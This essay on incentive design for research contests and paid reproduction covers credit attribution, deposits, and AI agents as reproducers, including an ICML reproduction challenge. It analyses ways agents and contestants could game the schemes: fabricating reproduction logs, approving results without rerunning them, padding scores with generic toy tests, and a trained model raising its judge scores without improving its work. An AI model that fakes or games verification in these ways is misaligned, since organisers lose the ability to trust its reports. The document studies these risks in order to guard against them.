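A milestone works well only if the organiser knows how hard the problem is. If the milestone is too easy, someone soon collects the money and the others have no reason to continue. If it is too hard, nobody tries. Prizes for interim leaders are safer because somebody always leads. In the uniform version with six dates, the prize rises from 5% of the budget on the first date to 25% on each of the last two.

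These rules have small effects on the top score, even when they bring in a third more submissions. In the model, a sponsor could save about half the prize money, but that is as much because the top score depends little on the prize as because paying early helps. If contestants submit every attempt, the extra submissions also increase the amount of review by a third.

Lemus and Marshall then ran an experiment with 405 students in 81 groups. Each group had 11 days to solve a prediction problem for $100 in gift cards. In some groups, the first student to reach a target error won $30 and the final leader won $70. The best error in these groups was 0.054 lower than in groups with a single prize, a large difference given the average of 0.174 across all groups. Paying the $30 instead to whoever led after nine days made no detectable difference. The target may have worked well partly because the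 researchers had used the same problem before and set the target at the typical winning error, which an organiser with an unsolved problem can't do.

### A baseline for everyone

Some collaborations between agents build on each new best result without offering any money. *Autoresearch_at_home* (austinbaggio, 2026) describes one that began in March 2026, in which volunteers run agents on their own graphics processors to improve a shared language model. An agent reads the current best result, changes the training program, runs the experiment and publishes the outcome, even if it failed. If the agent's version lowers the error on the validation data, it becomes the baseline for every other agent.

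The description mentions no payment and no rule for dividing credit between a new record and the ones before it. Volunteers who want to see what agents can do together may not need either. If $100,000 were at stake, the project would have to decide what to pay an agent whose published failure saved the others a week of work, and how to stop people from reporting made-up failures.

### Credit for earlier work

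The simplest way to reward earlier contributors is to ask record-setters whose work they used, as Boudreau and Lakhani did when they reserved half the prize money for those contributors. But if accounts are easy to create, a contestant can name another account of their own. Suppose Ben uses Ana's solution to earn a $20,000 payment, half of which goes to the source he declares. If he names Ana, he keeps $10,000. If he first posts a slightly altered copy of her solution from a second account and names that account, he gets the full $20,000. Download records would not show whose work he used, because agents can easily read every public submission, and each contestant will probably have downloaded Ana's.

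Software can look for the source instead. To reconstruct who had built on whom in the sphere problem, Bianchi and colleagues described each arrangement by 140 numbers, such as how often certain angles occur between spheres. They then measured the similarity of two submissions as

exp(−d/M),

where d is the distance between their two sets of numbers and M is the median distance between all pairs. They treated the most similar earlier submission as the parent, provided that the similarity was at least 0.48, or 0.42 if both came from the same agent. With a cut-off of 0.48, d has to be less than about 73% of the median distance.

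They designed this method to study the history of the solutions, not to divide money, and contestants could defeat it in several ways. Of the 140 numbers, 27 depend on the order in which a submission lists the spheres, so shuffling the list changes them without moving any sphere. Because each submission has only one parent, someone could post a slight variation of the leading solution and get the credit for whatever comes next. Hundreds of nearly identical submissions would also lower the median distance, which could push genuine links below the cut-off.

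Comparing solutions for similarity can also miss borrowed methods, because a solution that uses somebody else's technique may not look like any of theirs. KawaiiCorgi's rounding trick later helped agents find arrangements with more spheres, and agents on the site discussed optimisation techniques with one another.

Even with a reliable family tree, the way the organiser divides the money can reward slicing again. Suppose half of what each record receives goes to its author and the rest to its parent record, and so on back to the oldest ancestor, whose author gets whatever remains. If Ben's solution builds directly on Ana's original and earns $20,000, Ana gets $10,000. If he inserts three tiny steps of his own between the two solutions, she gets only $1,250.

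The organiser can avoid this by dividing the ancestors' share in proportion to the gains they made, since slicing doesn't change those gains. But that again leaves nothing for the person whose new method scored badly at first. If the organiser automatically pays for steps that bring no gain, contestants can make up such steps to collect the money.

Another way to measure an ingredient's contribution is to remove it from the final solution and score the rest. Prime Intellect's stronger agents did this after combining improvements, to drop whatever no longer helped. At $4 per training run, testing 20 ingredients eight times each would cost $640. This can show that an idea matters even if it scored badly when it first appeared, although someone still has to establish whose idea it was. The measured contributions also may not add up to the total gain. If two changes work only as a pair, removing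 either one loses the whole benefit, so each gets full credit.

Some of the decision is therefore better left to people. The organiser could pay $80,000 in proportion to gains and keep $20,000 for judges to award after the contest, when it is clearer which ideas proved useful. The judges would need to examine only the work behind the final solution, not all 10,000 attempts. If that meant 20 submissions, and each cost $50 to review, the total would be $1,000. Contestants would have to trust the judges, but someone with a promising method that doesn't yet beat the record would have a reason to publish it.

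## Paying for reproduction

An improvement is worth paying for only if it is real. An independent rerun, or reproduction, can test that, but contestants have little reason to do one. Suppose the leading solution in the invented contest has a 10% chance of being wrong, and each of the other 19 contestants is about to spend $1,000 building on it. Rerunning it first costs $300 but saves the contestant who does it an expected $100, so nobody does it, even though one rerun would save the 19 contestants an expected $1,900 between them.

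Prizes for rank don't reward people for confirming a rival's result, because doing so doesn't improve their own rank. The runner-up has a strong reason to disprove the winner's result, but since they get the $100,000 only if the rerun fails, the organiser can't simply trust their verdict. Nobody gains by checking the submission in twelfth place, even if others have borrowed its ideas.

Reproduction is scarce outside contests too. According to *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification by Journals* (2026), most journals and conferences ask authors for statements or checklists, which do not guarantee that anyone independent has run the experiments. Much of the harm from flawed papers falls on people other than their authors. *Position* (2025), which argues that machine-learning conferences should have a refutation track, points out that researchers waste time building on such papers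 and that acclaim for them encourages others to be less rigorous.

### How often to check

Suppose a false result earns a contestant g if nobody checks it, and costs them a deposit D if the organiser catches it. If the organiser checks with probability p, submitting the false result earns on average

(1 − p)g − pD,

which is negative when

p > g/(g + D).

The table shows this threshold for a gain of $10,000, assuming that the false result cost nothing to make.

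| Deposit | Share of results the organiser must check |
|---|---|
| None | All |
| $1,000 | 91% |
| $10,000 | 50% |
| $90,000 | 10% |

If a false result costs k to make, the threshold falls to (g − k)/(g + D). With no deposit, a false result that costs $1,000 to make is unprofitable once the organiser checks more than 90% of results. If an agent can make it for $10, the organiser has to check more than 99.9%.

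Reruns also miss some false results. If they expose only 80% of them, a fake entry still earns $2,000 on average when the organiser checks every entry and takes no deposit. Checking can then make faking unprofitable only if the deposit exceeds $2,500, and a larger deposit keeps out more honest contestants.

The simplest remedy is to check only the results that would win and pay only after a successful rerun. The organiser reruns submissions in rank order until one succeeds. This takes two reruns on average if half of the top submissions fail, and ten if nine in ten fail. At $500 each, ten reruns would cost $5,000, or 5% of the prize in the invented contest. When OpenAI reran the record entries in Parameter Golf, it also confirmed that each had been a record on the day it arrived.

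But a contestant could invent 1,000 results that score above the best honest one, and the organiser would have to rerun them all before reaching it. A refundable deposit equal to the cost of the rerun would prevent this. Rerunning submissions only until one reproduces also leaves lower-scoring ones unchecked, which matters if contestants can build on one another's work.

### Who checks the reproducers?

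An organiser who can't do the reruns has to pay someone else, who may also be tempted to cheat. Suppose a rerun costs the reproducer $100 and one result in ten is false. With a flat fee of $200 per report, an honest reproducer makes $100. Someone who writes "the result holds" without running anything makes $200 and is right nine times out of ten.

Paying only for failures has the opposite fault. If the organiser accepts every reported failure, reproducers will report only failures. If it confirms each failure before paying, reproducers earn nothing from false alarms, but the organiser still has to spend money investigating them. The reward would also have to exceed $1,000, because a reproducer needs ten reruns on average to find one false result. If the scheme worked so well that only one result in a hundred was false, the reward would have to rise to $10,000.

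An organiser can detect careless reproducers by mixing in results whose status it already knows. Suppose half of these planted results are true and half are false, and a wrong verdict on one costs the reproducer $1,000. Someone who guesses will get half of them wrong, so if a fifth of all the results are planted, guessing costs $100 per report on average. That is the same as the cost of a rerun, so the organiser needs to plant slightly more than a fifth. Each useful report then costs about 25% more. The planted results must also be hard to recognise, because an agent may notice that a mistake looks artificial or find the original paper online.

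Paying two people to rerun each result independently doubles the cost, and they will still agree if both write "the result holds" without checking. Even honest reproducers may make the same mistake. If each misses 20% of false results, and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of false results will get past both. If they use the same AI model, the figure could be close to 20%. Siow and colleagues' system for detecting misconduct by research agents used one company's model to propose violations and another company's model to verify them, because models tend to favour their own output.

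Reproducers can also publish a log of every command and its output. That makes it harder to skip the work, but an agent can invent the log too, unless the experiment runs on a computer the organiser controls. Even a genuine log shows only that a program ran, so somebody still has to decide whether the program tested the claim.

A subtler scheme pays reproducers for agreeing with one another. A plain bonus for agreement fails because everyone can collect it by always writing "the result holds". To prevent this, the organiser can pay $600 when two reproducers agree on the same result and deduct $600 when one's verdict on that result matches the other's verdict on a different result. Someone who always gives the same answer then earns nothing on average. Accurate reproducers always agree on the same result, but their verdicts on different results match only 82% of the time. Each therefore earns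 $108 on average, just enough to pay for the rerun.

This formula rewards any shared habit, even one unrelated to the truth. Suppose two agents write "the result holds" only when the code comes with clear instructions, as it does in one submission in four. Each would earn $225 on average without running anything. An organiser who wants to pay for agreement still needs to plant some results of known status to catch such agents.

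### Paying people to find errors

ERROR, a project based at the University of Bern, pays investigators to examine influential psychology papers for mistakes in code, statistics and citations. According to *ERROR*, investigators receive a base rate plus an amount that depends on how serious their findings are. The base rate makes it worthwhile to examine a paper that turns out to be sound. The extra payment gives investigators a reason to look carefully, but also a reason to exaggerate, so somebody else has to judge how serious an error is.

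ERROR also pays the authors if their work proves reliable. They must agree to the examination beforehand and commit to appropriate action if it finds problems. The project's leader, Malte Elson, argued in Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors* that science can't "rely on coincidental discovery of errors". The project planned 100 reviews over four years. In *The ERROR project*, Elson reported that it had published four, one of which found a major error affecting a core conclusion.

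Four papers are too few to estimate how common such errors are, and they are not a random sample. Elson acknowledges that requiring consent leaves out many highly cited papers. Authors who know their work is weak can refuse. A contest organiser can avoid this problem by requiring entrants to agree to a rerun.

The Institute for Replication, an international network that mainly checks social science, usually rewards reproducers with co-authorship of a joint paper. Brodeur (2024), the economist who runs it, describes rules meant to keep reports fair. Reproducers can't be colleagues, friends or recent collaborators of the original authors, and they have to write down their planned analysis in advance. The chair reviews the report and sends it to the original authors, and the institute publishes it with any reply. About 95% of the authors he contacted responded. The institute publishes both successful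 and failed reproductions, so a reproducer gets credit either way.

Co-authorship is a weak reward for work that can take weeks. About half of the teams in the institute's large project on economics and political science spent 5 to 20 days on their reports. A participant in one of the institute's one-day events, where teams begin such reports, wrote in *Replication Games* that the work achieved "wasn't worth the effort". For research that uses non-public data, which is harder to obtain, the Institute for Replication (2023) offered up to $5,000 as well as co-authorship.

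The verdict may depend on who does the checking. In the project on economics and political science, Brodeur and his co-authors asked six independent teams what predicted whether results held up. Most of the teams found that more experienced reproducers confirmed fewer results. Experienced reproducers may be better at finding problems, or they may choose papers they already doubt. An organiser can tell these explanations apart by assigning results to reproducers at random.

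The institute's work with the journal *Psychological Science* illustrates what a rerun involves. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 67 teams that examined 64 articles from 2024 and 2025.

| Starting point | Fully reproduced | Partly reproduced | Not reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' final dataset | 58% | 33% | 9% |
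| Raw data | 28% | 34% | 37% |

Many authors had not shared the raw data or the code that cleaned it. An organiser who reruns only the last step of a submission would therefore miss any mistake or manipulation in how the contestant prepared the data. Teams found errors in about 63% of the articles. Most errors were minor, but about a quarter of the articles had a problem that could affect the estimates or their interpretation.

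Where the documentation gave clear instructions, 87.5% of articles reproduced fully from the final data, compared with about half where instructions were unclear or missing. Careful researchers probably write better instructions, so the instructions may not have caused all of that difference, but contest rules can easily require them. The rules should also prohibit changes to a package after submission, since some packages appeared to have changed after publication.

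The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) rewards reproducers with a publication and a place at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Reports must first pass review at a journal, according to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026). MLRC's *Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge* (2026) lists 16 accepted papers this year. Review this thorough can't keep up with thousands of claims that take little effort to produce.

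### AI agents as reproducers

In 2024, Princeton University's *CORE* tested AI agents on tasks based on 91 published papers. The hardest tasks required an agent to install the software, run a paper's code and answer questions about the output, and the best agent completed only 22% of them. By 2026, researchers were using AI to check thousands of papers.

Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran a language model on 4,452 sets of data and code from five leading economics journals. It found discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices. A discrepancy can be a misprint in a table, so this doesn't mean that 78% of the conclusions were wrong. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, cites a check commissioned by The Economist in which several AI models and a human reviewer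 examined 100 papers accepted by the top five journals. They found 4,158 issues, but only one paper in ten had a serious error.

AI-written papers did much worse in a separate check. The same article reports that an AI verifier found at least one severe error in 842 of 1,000 economics papers produced by AI agents. The two checks used different methods, so their error rates can't be compared directly. If the 842 figure is even roughly right, an organiser should expect most AI-written research papers to contain a serious mistake.

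Experts have found that some AI checkers rarely raise false alarms. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* (Iversen, Nasri and colleagues), an agent checked 100 randomly chosen papers against their code. It could obtain code for 87 of them, and it reported 609 discrepancies in those. Eleven researchers examined 120 of the discrepancies and judged 1.7% incorrect, or 10% incorrect or trivial. Only 8% of the papers had code that the agent could find for every result it traced. The researchers' review measured how often the agent was right when it reported a problem, but not how many problems it missed.

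Training can make smaller models better at replicating papers. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) describes Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model that outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at replicating papers it had not seen in training. The automatic judge that scored replications during training agreed with human assessments, but a model trained this way may also learn to raise its scores in ways that don't improve its replications.

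When fewer results are false, a larger share of rejections are mistakes. Suppose an agent detects 90% of false results and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones. If one result in ten is false, a third of its rejections are mistakes, and this rises to 85% if only one in a hundred is false. A failed rerun therefore needs a person's review too, especially if a deposit is at stake.

### 6,816 logbooks in 19 days

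Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and rents out computing, and alphaXiv, a site for discussing papers, ran the largest test of paid reproduction by agents. They invited people to use coding agents to reproduce papers from ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. The test ran from 15 July to 2 August 2026 (Hugging Face, *ICML 2026 Agent Repro*, 2026). Participants published each attempt as a logbook of experiments, failures and results.

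Organisers divided each paper into claims. Fully reproducing or fully falsifying a claim earned two points, a small-scale "toy" test earned one, and anything else earned none (Hugging Face, 2026). Each participant could earn points for only one logbook per paper. First and second place received $2,000 and $1,000 in computing credit, and two special awards of $500 went to the best reproduction with human involvement and the best negative result. Another $500 in credit was for people who used alphaXiv's agent software.

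Paying the same for either verdict removes the reason to favour one. But the rules also rewarded volume, so participants had good reason to choose the easiest claims to settle. The two leaders produced 363 and 352 logbooks, or about 19 a day each.

Hugging Face's guide for agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, required them to record the exact commands and outputs, publish all their files and label toy tests as such. An automated judge then read each logbook and gave a verdict on every claim. The organisers personally checked only the potential winners. For the two special awards alone, the organisers required a public record of the agent's full session, even though such a record would have helped detect invented work in any logbook.

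Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, from Hugging Face, reports that 1,221 participants examined 35,908 claims in 2,226 papers. About half of the papers had at least one verified claim, but only 266 were reproduced in full. In 23% of the papers, at least one claim was in dispute or had been falsified by an agent, though some of these papers may also have had a verified claim. Many claims remained unresolved because data or code was missing or the tests were too small.

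Some of the findings were valuable. Agents found a flawed theorem about robustness and a paper whose code optimised something different from its stated formula. Several authors confirmed the problems and began corrections. But reviewers also disproved some of the supposed falsifications.

The sponsors spent $19,500, or about $9 per paper and less than $3 per logbook. Hugging Face gave $20 in computing credit to each of the first 750 participants, for a total of $15,000, and the prizes added $4,500. Participants also paid for their own agents, and many probably took part out of interest, so an organiser who had to cover every cost would pay more.

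An accepted logbook does not settle whether a paper's claim is true. A user replying to a post by ProCreations, the second-place participant, rebuilt the leaderboard from public records and found 405 claims for which the judge had accepted one logbook that verified the claim and another that falsified it. In one case, a corollary covered a range of values, including the upper end. ProCreations tested the upper end and found that the claim failed there. Another participant tested mostly lower values, attributed a miss near the upper end to slow convergence, and reported that the claim held. The judge accepted both logbooks because each supported its own conclusion.

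Some participants found ways to earn points with little work. In *Falsification logbook*, ProCreations marked six claims in one paper as false after a few seconds of arithmetic on the paper's own figures. For example, the paper said an accuracy had fallen by 39.7%, when it had fallen by 39.7 percentage points, or 60%. Such corrections are useful, but they don't test whether an experiment would give the same result again. Under the rules, they could still earn 12 points, as much as rerunning six experiments.

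In *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, JIghomena gave a language model five mathematics problems as a stand-in for a paper about recommending AI agents to users. JIghomena called this a toy test in the logbook and predicted one point for each of five claims. For another paper, JIghomena used a similar test with ten problems and predicted two points. A judge who rewards such work makes it profitable to run one generic test and attach it to hundreds of papers.

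The conflicts help an organiser decide which claims to check. At $50 per claim, having a person check the 405 disputed claims would cost about $20,000, compared with $1.8 million for all 35,908. But participants could read earlier logbooks on the same paper, so two logbooks that agreed were not necessarily independent. Keeping each logbook private until a second one arrives would make agreement more informative.

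### What cheap reruns cannot check

When a program can repeat the whole experiment, reruns can be cheap enough to keep up with the number of claims. In the search model, finding an honest result takes an average of 500 attempts at $10 each, or $5,000. If repeating it also costs $10, checking is 500 times cheaper than discovery. An invented result costs nothing to make, but a $10 deposit covers its rerun, so the organiser can afford to check every contestant's best submission, not just the winner's.

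This advantage largely disappears if the result depends on a new experiment. An agent can repeat the analysis of a survey with 1,000 participants, but only a new survey can show whether other people would answer the same way. If participants cost $10 each and the researcher's work costs $1,000, repeating the survey costs $11,000. Replacing the researcher with a $10 agent lowers that only to $10,010, while inventing the answers costs almost nothing. An organiser who could afford to repeat one survey in ten would need a $90,000 deposit to deter a false claim worth $10,000. Paying an independent laboratory to collect the data in the first place would be more practical.

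Data can also be expensive or private. A hospital may be unable to share patient records, and a company may have spent millions of dollars training the model behind its result. Sometimes the owner can run the organiser's code and return only the output, but the organiser then has to trust the owner. A smaller experiment costs less but may miss the effect. In the ICML challenge, shorter tests missed some counterexamples that appeared only after long runs.

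A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language for very little money, but it can't tell whether the formal statement means what the organiser intended. A contestant might add an assumption that nothing satisfies, which makes the theorem true but useless. Alexis Akira Toda of Emory University, quoted by Cowen, found that for informal proofs in economic theory, AI makes it cheaper to check a suspected flaw but "does not yet reliably substitute" for the human judgement that finds it. The organiser still needs an expert to read the definitions and the statement of the theorem. The organiser should write the formal statement before the contest opens, so that the expert has to read it only once.
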